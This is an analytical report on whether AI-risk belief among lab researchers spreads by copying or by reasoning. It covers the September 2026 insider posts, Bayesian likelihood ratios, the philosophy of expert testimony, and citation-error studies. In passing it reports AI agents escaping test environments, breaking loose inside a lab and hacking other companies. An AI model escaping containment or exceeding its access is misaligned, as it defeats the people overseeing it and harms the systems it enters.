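# How to tell whether belief in AI risk spreads by copying or by shared reasoning

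## The claim that AI risk belief spreads by copying, and the rival explanations

In September 2026, half a dozen current and former researchers at the leading AI companies said publicly, within about a day of one another, that the technology they work on might kill everyone. Some skeptics answered that this kind of fear spreads from person to person like an infection, so the number of frightened experts is weak evidence of danger. Whether the skeptics are right depends on how people come to hold the belief, which researchers can study without first settling whether AI is dangerous.

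In this report, AI risk belief means the belief that advanced AI has a substantial chance of causing human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster. The belief is about systems that nobody has built yet. Evan Hubinger, one of the people who spoke up that week, leads alignment science (research on making AI systems behave as their makers intend) at the AI company Anthropic. He called the risk from existing models "low", according to a BBC report relayed in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026).

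Insiders often express the belief as p(doom), their own estimate of the probability that such a disaster will happen. Unlike an insurer's estimate of the risk of house fires, it isn't based on measured frequencies. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) explains that inside a lab, a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. "Doom" also covers several paths to catastrophe, from people using AI to design biological weapons to systems escaping human control. Speakers also mean different outcomes and time spans. Hubinger's figure, above 10%, is for human extinction within the next decade. The 25% that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Axios in 2025 is for things going "really, really badly", which could stop well short of extinction.

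### The week of 8 September 2026

On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned after three years of research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". In the sentence the press quoted most, he wrote that those who build AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the end of the decade. Two days later the thread had over 150 million views, according to *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all* (Forlini, 2026). *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) notes that Jan Leike's similar resignation post from OpenAI in May 2024 had drawn 6.1 million.

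Other insiders followed quickly. A post's identification number on X encodes the moment of posting, so anyone can put the posts in order to the minute. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reprints most of them, and a Chinese roundup, 虎嗅网's *Anthropic研究员辞职刷屏，4天7位AI大牛警告，AI或灭绝人类？* (2026), links to several more. In universal time, seven hours ahead of California, the order was this:

| Time (UTC) | Who | What they posted |
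|---|---|---|
| 8 Sept, 17:27 | Aidan Clark, vice president of research at OpenAI | For the first time asked himself whether things are moving too fast; "honestly not sure" |
| 9 Sept, 00:04 | Jacob Coxon, leaving Anthropic | Announced his resignation and gave the warning |
| 01:27 | Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Called Coxon correct; said that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence |
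| 04:42 | Jason Wolfe, OpenAI | Gave no probability of literal extinction, but called the pace "frankly terrifying" |
| 05:26 | Alex Turner, who left Google DeepMind in June | Said that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone |
| 06:16 | Jonathan Richard Schwarz, formerly of Google DeepMind | Said that he left over the concentration of power in the labs |
| 06:18 | Samuel Marks, Anthropic | Said that AI developers believe in the extinction risk, and gave reasons for worry |
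| 16:15 | Anna Wang, Anthropic | Called Coxon's view common among her peers |
| 21:24 | Drake Thomas, Anthropic | Said that he and his colleagues are scared and are not marketing |

Press accounts are slightly imprecise about the intervals. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) says Hubinger replied "the following day", but he replied after 83 minutes. *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (Slashdot, 2026) notes that Clark expressed his doubts only hours before Coxon's thread; the gap was about six and a half hours. Clark was unsure about the pace of research and made no claim about extinction, so his post is not quite a case of AI risk belief. Schwarz was worried about something else altogether.

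The alarm began before that Tuesday. Two days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published an essay calling for the whole industry to slow down, as Constantin (2026) reported on 6 September in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*. In late July, staff of several AI companies had signed an open letter urging the US government to slow the pace of development so that safety work could catch up. ABC11's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported the letter on 29 July. Lichtenberg counts more than 1,100 signers, including Pachocki and Anthropic co-founders, while Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman (2026) put the number at nearly 1,400 in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, the CNN story on Coxon's resignation. Before the letter, a series of people had publicly left AI companies, from Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in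 May 2023, to Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril".

In *The contagion of fear* (2026), an essay on his blog The Observation Deck, the computer engineer Bryan Cantrill read the episode as contagion. He described Coxon as "more vector than index case", meaning that Coxon probably got his fears from someone else.

The decision to post clearly spread from person to person. Most of the later posts quote Coxon's or Hubinger's, and their authors probably didn't all choose that night independently. But a post can prompt people to speak up without changing what they believe. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise AI systems that outperform them), had already signed the July letter. Turner wrote that thinking about how to stop such a disaster had been his day job. Axios' *Anthropic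 insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) draws on months of conversations with dozens of people inside Anthropic and OpenAI, and describes them as "increasingly spooked". To the Zeteo team, the replies read as if their authors had been "holding it in". The sequence of posts therefore shows when people spoke up, whereas the contagion claim is largely about how they came to be worried, months or years earlier.

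### Five ways to end up agreeing

Copying, in the narrow sense the skeptics' claim requires, means adopting a conclusion because others hold it, without weighing the reasons for it. For example, an engineer in her first month at an AI company hears her senior colleagues all talk at lunch as if disaster were a real possibility. She assumes they have looked into it, and by the end of the month she talks the same way. If a friend asks her what exactly would go wrong, she can only say that her colleagues believe it could happen.

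Lichtenberg describes what researchers call an information cascade, in which latecomers rationally stop consulting their own judgment because the beliefs of everyone before them seem like stronger evidence than anything they could work out alone. People form most of their beliefs about medicine or distant countries in a similar way.

Now suppose one of the colleagues gives her an essay such as *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which argues for extinction risk in steps. The first step is that AI abilities do not stop at the human level. The second is that a superintelligent system, one that surpasses people at everything, would very likely pursue goals. The third is that these would very likely be the wrong goals, and the fourth is that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal. She accepts the first step, doubts the third, and ends up worried, though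 less worried than the colleague who gave her the essay. She would not have the belief without him, but it now rests on the steps, and she would revise it if somebody showed her a flaw in the second one. This is shared reasoning, in which people reach the same conclusion by weighing the same arguments or evidence, even if they learned these from others.

The word "contagion" obscures the difference between copying and reasoning, because a belief can spread from one person to their friends, and then to their friends' friends, in either way. A geometry proof also spreads through a school from person to person, but each pupil who follows it has checked it. Evidence about who introduced whom to AI risk therefore doesn't show whether people copied the belief or reasoned their way to it after hearing the idea.

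The posts that night gave readers both reports of other people's beliefs and reasons to weigh. Coxon's most quoted sentence is a report of what other people believe and contains no argument, so someone frightened by that sentence alone has copied the belief. Forlini complained that the thread was vague and came with no proof. Marks opened with the same sort of report, adding that more senior employees were more concerned, but then gave reasons. He wrote that developers cannot program AI systems to behave as they would like, that systems from several developers had recently hacked their way out of secure test environments and into real companies, and that existing methods can nudge a system towards better behavior but cannot robustly align it. Readers can check the claim about the hacking and argue with the rest.

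Independent assessment is a stricter standard, because it requires reaching a conclusion without knowing what others concluded. A network-security specialist who had read nothing about AI catastrophe might study the logs of an AI agent that broke out of a test and decide on her own that nobody could contain a much more capable one. Agreement between several people like her would be impressive, but such people must be very rare inside the AI companies. A researcher who had recently left one of these companies told CNN, in remarks relayed by Slashdot, that nobody can spend more than a few hours in that community without noticing how many people are worried, and that the subject comes up at parties. Someone who has noticed may still think the matter through carefully, but already knows what many others concluded.

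People can also agree because of common exposure, in which an outside event changes many minds at once without any influence between them. For example, two engineers at rival companies who have never met might each test a new model, watch it break into a system they had thought secure, and become frightened. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) lists several such events from 2026. By March Anthropic had found that its Mythos model could hack at the level of a nation state. In May AI agents began to break loose inside OpenAI, and by July such agents were hacking other companies. In August the public learned that the affair had been much worse than the first announcements implied. Eliezer Yudkowsky is among the best-known proponents of the view that superhuman AI would kill everyone, so the selection is partisan, but everybody in the field followed news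 of these events. Lichtenberg also places the July letter just after the reported escape of two OpenAI models from a test environment.

Insiders also share a kind of exposure that the public lacks, since they see models before release. Coxon, for example, has said that his job at first felt like any other mathematical research, and that he became afraid when he looked at the abilities his colleagues expected of the next models. 不懂经 (2026), in the Chinese essay *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？*, relays this account from interviews in New York Magazine. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarizes an Axios report that by late November many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that their companies could safely release their most capable internal models. None of this rules out copying. Coxon's account is a recollection, and someone who had absorbed the mood of an office could sincerely give the same one.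 Colleagues can also talk each other into, or out of, an expectation about a model that does not exist yet. Still, common exposure would explain why Clark and Coxon went public on the same day even if neither had influenced the other.

The last explanation needs no change of mind at all. Homophily is the tendency of similar people to form ties. Two students in different cities worry about AI, each applies to the same safety team for that reason, and they become friends there. Anyone who surveyed the team would find friends who agree, though neither ever persuaded the other of anything. Anthropic itself began in something like this way, when OpenAI employees with concerns about safety left to start a company of their own, as Gold and colleagues recount. And 不懂经 observes of the eight former lab employees whom New York Magazine interviewed that they had known about the danger all along, and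 that some had joined because of it. Where a company attracts worried people, one should expect its staff to be worried even if nobody there ever influences anybody. (Separating homophily from influence in data about who knows whom is a hard formal problem, and dates alone do not always solve it.)

Real people's beliefs come from a mix of these sources. Imagine a researcher who read an essay on AI risk at university and found most of it convincing, chose his employer partly for that reason, took the figure of 10% from his team leader because he had no idea how to estimate one, and became much more frightened after the hacking incidents of July. He copied the number, but he reasoned his way to the worry from an argument somebody gave him, and an event that affected the whole field at once made it stronger. It would be wrong to classify his belief as simply copied or simply reasoned, and the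 same is true for AI researchers as a group. It makes more sense to ask where each part of a belief came from.

### The likelihood ratio

Nobody can watch a belief form in someone else's head. What outsiders can observe are traces, such as shared wording, similar probability figures, the dates on which people met and changed their minds, or the way they respond to a good argument and a bad one. A trace helps only if the rival explanations predict it with different probabilities. The usual measure of that difference is the likelihood ratio, the probability of the trace under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another:

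likelihood ratio = P(trace, if they copied) ÷ P(trace, if the rival explanation holds)

By Bayes' rule, a person's odds after seeing the trace equal their odds before seeing it, multiplied by the ratio. A ratio above 1 shifts the odds towards copying, a ratio below 1 shifts them towards the rival, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

Suppose two worried researchers both use the word "alignment", and a skeptic offers this as a sign that one got his opinions from the other. Suppose also that a copier would use the word with probability 0.95, and someone who had weighed the arguments independently would use it with probability 0.90, because every informed person uses it and the field has hardly any alternative. The word is then 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06, times as likely under copying as under independent reasoning. A reader who had thought the two equally likely would move from 50% to 51.4%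 in favor of copying. Ten such words would multiply the odds by only about 1.7, even if each counted as separate evidence. They would not, because people pick up these words together after reading just a couple of papers in the field.

The contrasting case begins with a real error in a CNN story, where Gold and colleagues wrote that Hubinger put the chance of extinction under 10%. He had written that it was over 10%. Now suppose, as an invented example, that a second reporter prints the same error. She may have taken the figure from CNN or read Hubinger's post herself. If she took it from CNN, the probability that she would repeat the error might be 0.3, since many reporters would check the figure or leave it out. If she read the post, the probability that she would make the same error is perhaps 0.001. The error is therefore 300 times as likely (0.3 ÷ 0.001) if she copied CNN. A reader who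 had given copying one chance in eleven, or odds of 1 to 10, would end up at odds of 30 to 1, or about 97%.

The technical term was far more probable under copying than the mistake was (0.95 against 0.3), but the mistake is still much better evidence of copying because it would be so improbable if nobody had copied. That probability is the bottom of the fraction, and it is easy to overlook. The argument "If they were copying each other they would all sound alike, and they do all sound alike" uses only the top of the fraction, the probability that they would sound alike if they were copying.

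If the second reporter gets the figure right, the ratio is 0.7 ÷ 0.999, and the odds of copying fall by about 30%. This is much weaker evidence than a shared error, which can come close to settling whether someone copied.

A likelihood ratio also compares two particular hypotheses, so its value depends on which rival is chosen. For example, Hubinger replied to Coxon's post after 83 minutes. The short interval is overwhelming evidence that the post prompted him, rather than that he happened to speak out that evening for reasons of his own. But it is no evidence that he took the view from Coxon, rather than having held it for years and used the post as an occasion to voice it, because a quick reply is about equally probable either way. With five possible explanations, a trace that decides between one pair may not help with another. People often misread the spread of a belief among friends,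 which is evidence for copying over common exposure but not for copying over the passing on of an argument.

We also have to keep track of what was copied. The reversed figure would prove that a reporter copied a number. If a worried researcher had repeated it, the same calculation would show where he got the number, but not where he got the worry.

### Origin and truth

Even if every ratio heavily favored copying, AI might still be dangerous. Philosophers use the term "genetic fallacy" for concluding that a belief is true or false merely from how people came to hold it. Most people who correctly believe that smoking causes lung cancer learned it from doctors and cigarette packets and have never read a study on it. People also often reach false conclusions when they work things out for themselves.

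Lichtenberg makes the same point about the availability cascade, Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a process in which a claim seems more plausible simply because people keep hearing it. Their account doesn't require the claim to be false, and a true warning can gain plausibility this way as easily as a false one. We therefore can't tell from the 150 million views whether Coxon was right.

Copying does weaken one argument for AI risk, which is that many people believe in it. If ten engineers call a bridge unsafe but only one inspected it and the other nine took his word, their agreement rests on one inspection rather than ten, even if all ten sincerely refuse to drive across.

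## How much copying lowers the weight of agreement

Most people who hear that AI researchers are frightened cannot check the researchers' arguments, so they go by how many researchers are frightened and how much those researchers seem to know. The open letter of July 2026 had well over a thousand signatures, but the number of signers who assessed the arguments independently could be much smaller. A test for copying would help outsiders estimate that number. The test matters less to people who can follow the arguments, because they can weigh them directly.

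### Goldman's condition

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked whether a layperson faced with disagreeing experts should side with the larger camp. He imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru, but someone who has heard the guru learns nothing more by hearing the followers. Similarly, hearing a rumor from four people who all picked it up uncritically is no better than hearing it from one.

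Goldman made the point exact with likelihood ratios, this time comparing the hypothesis that a claim H is true with the hypothesis that it is false. Let X be the first believer and Y the second. The ratio for their joint agreement is a product of two factors:

[P(X believes H, if H is true) ÷ P(X believes H, if H is false)] × [P(Y agrees, if X believes H and H is true) ÷ P(Y agrees, if X believes H and H is false)]

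The left-hand factor is what X's belief is worth alone, and the right-hand factor is what Y adds. Y therefore strengthens the case for H only if

P(Y agrees, if X believes H and H is true) > P(Y agrees, if X believes H and H is false)

In other words, Y must be more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong. Goldman calls someone who is equally likely to agree either way a "non-discriminating reflector". Such a person may agree with X only 80% or 40% of the time. Zach Barnett's *Belief Dependence* gives the example of a student who rolls a die in a logic exam. He copies his neighbor's answer unless he rolls a six, in which case he writes the opposite. If his neighbor is good at logic, he is right more often than not, but someone who has already seen the neighbor's answer can learn from his only whether he rolled a six.

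Now suppose that an expert would conclude that AI is likely to cause a catastrophe with probability 0.8 if this is true and 0.2 if it is false. Her opinion has a likelihood ratio of 4, and takes an outsider who started at 50% to 80%. Then ten of her colleagues say that they agree. How far the outsider should move depends on how they made up their minds:

| How each of the ten decides | Agrees if she is right | Agrees if she is wrong | Ratio for all eleven | Outsider ends at |
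|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows her | 1 | 1 | 4 | 80% |
| Follows her four times in five, at random | 0.8 | 0.8 | 4 | 80% |
| Follows her almost always, with a slight eye for errors | 0.90 | 0.85 | 7.1 | 88% |
| Checks her reasons with some care | 0.9 | 0.6 | 231 | 99.6% |
| Ignores her and is as good as she is | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4.2 million | over 99.9999% |

(The numbers are invented, and the table assumes that each colleague catches or misses her errors separately from the others.)

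The colleagues who check with some care would still follow her into a mistake six times in ten, and anyone watching the office would probably call them followers. Yet the agreement of all ten adds a great deal, bringing the outsider to 99.6%. That figure depends heavily on the assumption that they check separately. If her mistake were one that either all ten would notice or none would, their agreement would add only as much as one colleague's, and the outsider would end at 86%.

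Goldman describes two ways in which Y can meet the condition. Y may never have relied on X at all, like a second eyewitness or a scientist who runs a separate experiment. Or Y may have listened to X's reasons, thought of objections that X never considered, found answers to them, and only then agreed. The latter is shared reasoning. A researcher who first heard about AI risk from a friend can therefore still add to the evidence, provided that a bad argument would have been less likely to convince her. (Experiments can test whether people discriminate in this way, and a later section deals with them.)

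The condition also applies to people who are not worried about AI risk. If an engineer dismisses the risk because everyone in his department finds it silly, and would do so whether or not they were right, his opinion adds nothing to the case against it.

### Followers who choose well

David Coady's *When experts disagree* (2007) argues against Goldman that his principle is not true in general and that his formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, recount Coady's example of a meteorologist who predicts a cold day. Several sensible neighbors believe her because they know her record. None of them can forecast the weather, but they may be good judges of forecasters, and a newcomer to the town can learn from their trust that she is worth listening to.

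Suppose the newcomer gives a cold day a 50% chance, and thinks the forecaster equally likely to be good (right 90% of the time) or useless (right 50% of the time). When she predicts cold, he should raise the chance to 70%. Suppose also that a neighbor who knows nothing about the weather has a 90% chance of trusting a good forecaster and a 30% chance of trusting a useless one. If the newcomer hears that this neighbor believes her, he should move to 80%. If ten such neighbors each form their own view of her and all trust her, he should move to 90%. A thousand would leave him at 90%, because he would already be sure that she is good, and good forecasters are right only 90% of the time.

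Goldman's inequality still holds in the example if the probabilities in it are the newcomer's. From his standpoint, the neighbor is more likely to agree when the forecast is right (0.69) than when it is wrong (0.40), because correct forecasts come more often from good forecasters. Coady refutes only the inference that somebody who defers completely on a question must add nothing. Deference can give information about the expert, but it can never make her conclusion more certain than her own reliability allows.

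The new employee who adopts her senior colleagues' fear of AI may be like the neighbor, if she has good grounds for trusting these colleagues in particular. Her grounds are weaker than his, though, because he sees the next morning whether it is cold, while nobody has a track record of forecasting human extinction. She can only judge her colleagues by how well they answer related questions, such as what the next model will be able to do.

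### What counts as dependence

In 2013 Jennifer Lackey argued that philosophers who discount dependent opinions have never managed to say what kind of dependence matters. Barnett presents her argument using three about equally good students taking a logic exam. Anna writes one answer, Beth writes the opposite, and Chad copies Beth. An onlooker who wants to cheat seems to have no reason to prefer Beth and Chad's answer to Anna's.

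Lackey replies that this depends on how Chad copied. If he first looked over Beth's work, or satisfied himself that she was a strong student, his agreement counts for something. Lackey calls this autonomous dependence, in which a person judges how reliable the source is, stays alert to signs that it is wrong, and compares the answer with what they already believe. If Chad copied blindly and would have copied any nonsense, his agreement is worthless, but Lackey attributes this to his irrationality, which means he was never Beth's equal as a judge. In either case, she doesn't need a rule that dependent opinions do not count.

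Barnett answers that if Chad copies Beth blindly, he gets exactly as many answers right as she does. If being someone's equal means being equally accurate, he is her equal, and only his dependence on her can explain why his answer adds nothing. Barnett also describes a case without copying or irrationality. Millions of people tell the sex of a chicken from the way it struts. The method is right 90% of the time, and Barnett stipulates that nobody misapplies it. If they all say that a certain chicken is male, an onlooker should be 90% confident, just as if only one of them had said so. This holds even if they have never met and each discovered the method alone.

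Barnett therefore defines one opinion as completely dependent on another if an onlooker who knew how both people work could have predicted it from the other with certainty, before hearing either. By this definition, Lackey's careful copier is not completely dependent. Suppose Beth is right five times in six, and Chad copies her but corrects half of her mistakes. Nobody can be sure beforehand that he will agree with her, so when he does, the probability that she is right rises from 83% to 91%. If he had worked alone and been as accurate as she is, his agreement would have raised it to 96%.

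In this exchange, Lackey showed that getting a belief from someone else doesn't by itself determine how much weight a person's opinion deserves. Goldman's condition still holds, and Barnett has extended it to people who have never been in contact. He also turns it into two questions about anyone who was persuaded by an argument: how likely they were to accept it if it was good, and how likely if it was bad. An outsider who can't answer these questions for AI researchers doesn't know how much weight their agreement deserves, and shouldn't assume by default that it deserves none.

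### The effective number of judgments

Real groups fall somewhere between ten clones and ten strangers. Statisticians have a simple formula for how much information such a group holds. Suppose that n equally accurate people each estimate some quantity, that their errors have variance σ², and that the errors of any two people have an average correlation of ρ (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if everyone makes the same error). The error of the group's average then has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n. The average of m people with unrelated errors has an error variance of σ² ÷ m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent people who would be as informative as the group:

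effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For 100 people at ρ = 0.2 this is 100 ÷ 20.8, or about 4.8. For seven people at ρ = 0.5 it is 7 ÷ 4, or 1.75.

Adding more people of the same kind hardly helps. At ρ = 0.2, a group of 1,400 has an effective number of 4.99, and a group of any size stays below 1 ÷ ρ, or 5. One can think of each person's error as having a private part and a shared part. Averaging cancels the private parts but not the shared part. The value of ρ therefore matters much more to an outsider than the number of signatures. At ρ = 0.01, the same 100 people would count as about 50.

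For AI risk, 0.2 and 0.5 are only illustrations, because nobody can measure ρ directly. It is a correlation between errors, and computing an error requires knowing the right answer. The correlation between opinions is no substitute. Barnett points out that two people who are each right five times in six must agree at least two-thirds of the time, even if they have never met. Wide agreement among researchers could therefore mean that their errors are highly correlated or that they are usually right. A statistician could measure ρ on AI forecasts whose outcomes are already known, but would then have to assume that it is similar for a question like extinction.

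People's errors can also be highly correlated when nobody copies anybody. A hundred researchers could each read the four-step case for extinction described earlier, alone and with care, and all miss the same subtle mistake in the step about wrong goals. Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, compares ten identical experts who decide separately to one person checking the same evidence ten times. By contrast, an economist and a security engineer who rarely go wrong in the same places have negatively correlated errors, so their agreement is worth more than that of two people whose errors are independent.

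Independence from other people's opinions does not guarantee that experts' agreement is better evidence. Dellsén, in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, offers a proof that, other things being equal, agreement is a better guide to truth among experts who are less inclined to defer to one another. The proof assumes that more and less deferential experts are equally likely to agree on a claim that is true. Wright shows that the result depends entirely on this assumption. Experts who influence one another agree more often overall, so if they don't agree more often on truths, all their extra agreement must be on falsehoods. If we instead assume that both groups are equally likely to agree on a falsehood, the result reverses and agreement among the more deferential experts becomes the better guide.

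Wright still values experts who decide for themselves because they bring more kinds of criticism to bear on a claim, though formal independence alone does not ensure this. But through discussion, two experts can also reach a truth that neither could have reached alone, if each can rule out alternatives that the other cannot. A skeptic of AI risk therefore needs evidence both that researchers influence one another and that this influence would have produced the same agreement if the danger were not real.

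### Miller's conditions for a consensus based on knowledge

Boaz Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, also thinks Goldman puts too much weight on separate routes to a belief. Members of large research teams divide up the work and rely on each other's results, and people have good reason to trust these teams more than individuals working alone. Separate causes can also push everyone towards the same mistake. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, medical scientists agreed that excess stomach acid caused ulcers. We now know that bacteria or painkillers cause most of them. But a prominent scientist had seemingly refuted the bacterial theory, accepted physiology suggested the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to live in, and drug companies earned more from long-term antacids than they would have from a single course of antibiotics.

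Miller therefore asks when knowledge explains an agreement better than luck, a shared bias or a decision to present a united front. He gives three conditions, and a group can meet each to a greater or lesser degree.

The condition Miller calls social calibration requires people to mean the same thing by the claim and to accept the same standards of evidence. His example of an agreement that arguably falls short is the document from a 1994 United Nations conference on population, which all the delegates could accept partly because terms such as "family planning" could be read in different ways. The best-known p(doom) figures have a similar problem, since Hubinger's and Amodei's are for different outcomes. To check this condition, an outsider would have to ask many researchers about the same outcome and date, and ask what finding would make them less worried. Two researchers who give the same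 probability agree on little else if one regards a model's misbehavior in a test as strong evidence and the other thinks it is irrelevant.

Apparent consilience of evidence means that several kinds of evidence, obtained by different methods, seem to support the same conclusion, and that the group isn't ignoring or suppressing evidence against its view. To judge this, an outsider would need to know what each researcher's worry rests on, and whether it would survive without any one of its supports. Worried researchers cite abstract arguments about goals, experiments on current models, and the break-outs of 2026. These may be less independent than they look. A break-out shows what a system can do, but inferring a risk of extinction from it also requires a reason to think that much more capable systems would have the wrong goals. If every line of evidence relies on the same argument for that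 step, an error in that argument would undermine them all.

The people who need this check will find it difficult, because anyone who can assess the evidence has little use for a head count. In a later review, *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, Miller makes a related criticism of the historian Naomi Oreskes, who judges the consensus on climate change by the quality of the theory behind it. He says that on her approach, the existence of a consensus is no longer a reason to believe anything. A layperson could at least find out whether specialists in separate fields became worried through their own work or all cite the same few essays.

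Miller's remaining condition, social diversity, is the easiest for a layperson to check. He imagines that several different kinds of studies all find passive smoking harmless, but that tobacco companies turn out to have paid for every one. Knowledge is then no longer the best explanation of why the studies agree. He therefore wants a consensus to include people with different employers, interests and backgrounds, which also guards against biases that no one has thought of. The philosopher Jacob Stegenga disagrees, arguing that rigorous methods of assessing evidence can guard against bias without social diversity.

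To judge how diverse the people worried about AI risk are, an outsider would need to know where they work, who funds them, what they studied and who their friends are. All nine people who posted in the week of 8 September work or used to work at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, so as a group they are not very diverse. Similar worry among well-informed people who have no job or friends at these companies, and no shares in them, would count for more. But people outside the companies have not seen the unreleased models, so the most diverse group available may also know less.

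The outsider would also have to work out which conclusion the insiders' interests favor. In Miller's example, the researchers reach the conclusion their funders want. An AI company might profit from a reputation for building something frighteningly powerful, and Drake Thomas of Anthropic evidently expected readers to suspect this motive when he wrote that he and his colleagues were not marketing. But employees who own shares could lose money if their warnings persuaded a government to slow the industry down.

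## Shared phrasing and shared errors

To judge how far worried researchers depend on one another, an outsider can start with their essays, posts and interviews, which are public and dated. Copying often shows in the wording, and the most useful evidence of it is shared mistakes, like the reversed Hubinger figure in the earlier example.

### Misprints in citations

Simkin and Roychowdhury, in *Read before you cite!*, used this idea to estimate how many scientists look up the papers they cite. They examined citations of a 1973 physics paper by Kosterlitz and Thouless. By late 2002 it had 4,301 citations, 196 of which had a mistake in the volume, page number or year. There were only 45 different mistakes, and one wrong page number appeared 78 times.

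The two engineers first put the chance of repeating someone's misprint by accident at 1 in 10,000. This is too low, since only 36 other numbers differ from a four-digit page number in exactly one digit. Simkin and Roychowdhury's longer study of twelve physics papers, *Stochastic modeling of citation slips*, allowed for the fact that some slips are more likely than others. There are more than fifty likely ways to misprint a typical reference, such as dropping a digit or swapping two. If a particular misprint made up a fiftieth of all slips, it should turn up about four times among 196 slips. For it to turn up 78 times by accident, authors who slipped would have had to make that same misprint 40% of the time.

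To get from these counts to the number of people who consulted the original, call the total number of misprints T and the number of distinct ones D. Somebody must have been the first to make each of the 45 distinct misprints, and there is no evidence that these people copied. The other 151 repeated a mistake that was already in print, so they presumably took the reference from another paper's list. If the first 45 all consulted the original, the share of readers is

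R ≈ D ÷ T = 45 ÷ 196 ≈ 0.23

The assumption about those 45 is weak because someone copying a reference can also mistype it. Simkin and Roychowdhury's *Theory of citing* (2011) reaches the same figure without it. Authors repeated each misprint 151 ÷ 45, or about 3.4, times on average. People who copy a reference don't know whether it contains a misprint, so they must copy correct references just as often. Each reference that came from the original was therefore copied about 3.4 times on average, counting copies of copies, and references from the original make up 1 ÷ (1 + 3.4), or 23%, of the total.

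A small correction is still necessary, because some copiers introduce a new misprint, and their copies then don't count as repeats of the old one. If N is the total number of citations, the corrected estimate is

R = (D ÷ T) × (N − T) ÷ (N − D) = (45 ÷ 196) × (4,105 ÷ 4,256) ≈ 0.22

The model assumes that each new author finds the reference in a randomly chosen paper that already cites the original. The author consults the original with probability R and otherwise copies the reference from that paper. Either way, they make a new misprint with the same small probability, here about 1%. The formula also assumes enough citations for the proportion of misprints to have stabilized. Without that assumption, the estimate falls to 0.17. Across all twelve papers, the simple ratio ranged from 0.12 to 0.58, and Simkin and Roychowdhury concluded that authors copy 70–90% of citations from other papers'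 reference lists.

Two problems with the data change the result only slightly. Some authors had repeated a misprint of their own or of a co-author, and counting each of these cases only once raises the simple estimate from 0.23 to 0.29. The citation database had also made mistakes. Of 88 supposed misprints checked in the original articles, 16 were correct.

The meaning of the result is less clear. Simkin and Roychowdhury call people who copied a reference "non-readers", but admit that they can't rigorously prove these people didn't read the paper. A physicist could know the Kosterlitz–Thouless paper almost by heart and still paste the reference from a colleague's bibliography. The misprint would show where he got the page number, but he could still have learned the physics from the paper itself.

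### Scribes and medical papers

Editors of ancient texts have reasoned in the same way since the nineteenth century, using a method associated with the German philologist Karl Lachmann. The author's own copy of an ancient work is almost always lost, so editors must work out how the surviving manuscripts are related. If manuscripts A and B both have the correct text of a line, the editor learns nothing about how they are related, since each scribe could have had it from the original by a separate route. If A and B both lack a line that C has, they probably descend from a lost copy that lacked it too. But editors give little weight to slips that any scribe might make. For example, when two neighboring lines end in the same word, a scribe's eye easily jumps from one to the other, so two scribes can leave out the same line independently.

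Once an editor establishes that a scribe copied manuscript B entirely from manuscript A, she ignores B, and would ignore fifty more copies like it. Goldman's argument about the guru's followers has the same form. The method is much harder to apply when a scribe used two manuscripts and corrected one from the other, which editors call contamination. Anyone who studies AI risk writing has to expect contamination, because most of the writers have read several of the same essays.

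Quotations pick up errors too. Simkin and Roychowdhury write that two sociologists, Jonathan and Stephen Cole, introduced three distortions when they quoted a passage by the philosopher José Ortega y Gasset. Hoerman and Nowicke later found seven papers that cited the Coles and quoted the same passage, and six of them had all three distortions.

Copying can also create a false impression of support even when every reference is accurate. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009), the neurologist Steven Greenberg studied the claim that in inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, patients' muscles produce β-amyloid, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease, and are damaged by it. He mapped 242 papers and the 675 citations between them. Only a few of the papers had data that bore directly on the claim. Four, all from one laboratory, supported it, while six weakened or contradicted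 it. The four supportive papers received 94% of the citations to this primary evidence. Authors without data of their own then cited one another, and sometimes presented an earlier author's hypothesis as established fact, although no experiment had been done in between.

Greenberg could show this because he could compare everything written later with the original data. No such data exist for human extinction by AI, but many smaller claims in the debate have an original that anyone can check, such as the result of an experiment or a survey.

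### Terms, examples and mistakes

Most of the phrases AI risk writers share are technical terms like "alignment" or "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would all tend to seek resources and avoid being switched off. As the calculation for "alignment" showed, such terms hardly distinguish copying from reasoning. At most, they show who has read the literature. Severin Field found that few AI experts had heard of instrumental convergence, and if that finding is typical, only a minority of experts have read that literature.

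Stock examples are more distinctive. In a thought experiment that the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2003, a superintelligent machine with the goal of making paperclips turns everything, including people, into paperclips. The argument would work equally well with stamps or staples, so two writers who both mention paperclips almost certainly got the example from the same source, directly or through others.

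The paperclip example is excellent evidence that a writer has encountered the argument, but poor evidence that the writer accepted it without thinking, because someone who had checked every step would probably use the same example. Moral philosophers all use the runaway trolley, yet they disagree about whether to divert it. Skeptics of AI risk also mention paperclips, often to make fun of the example.

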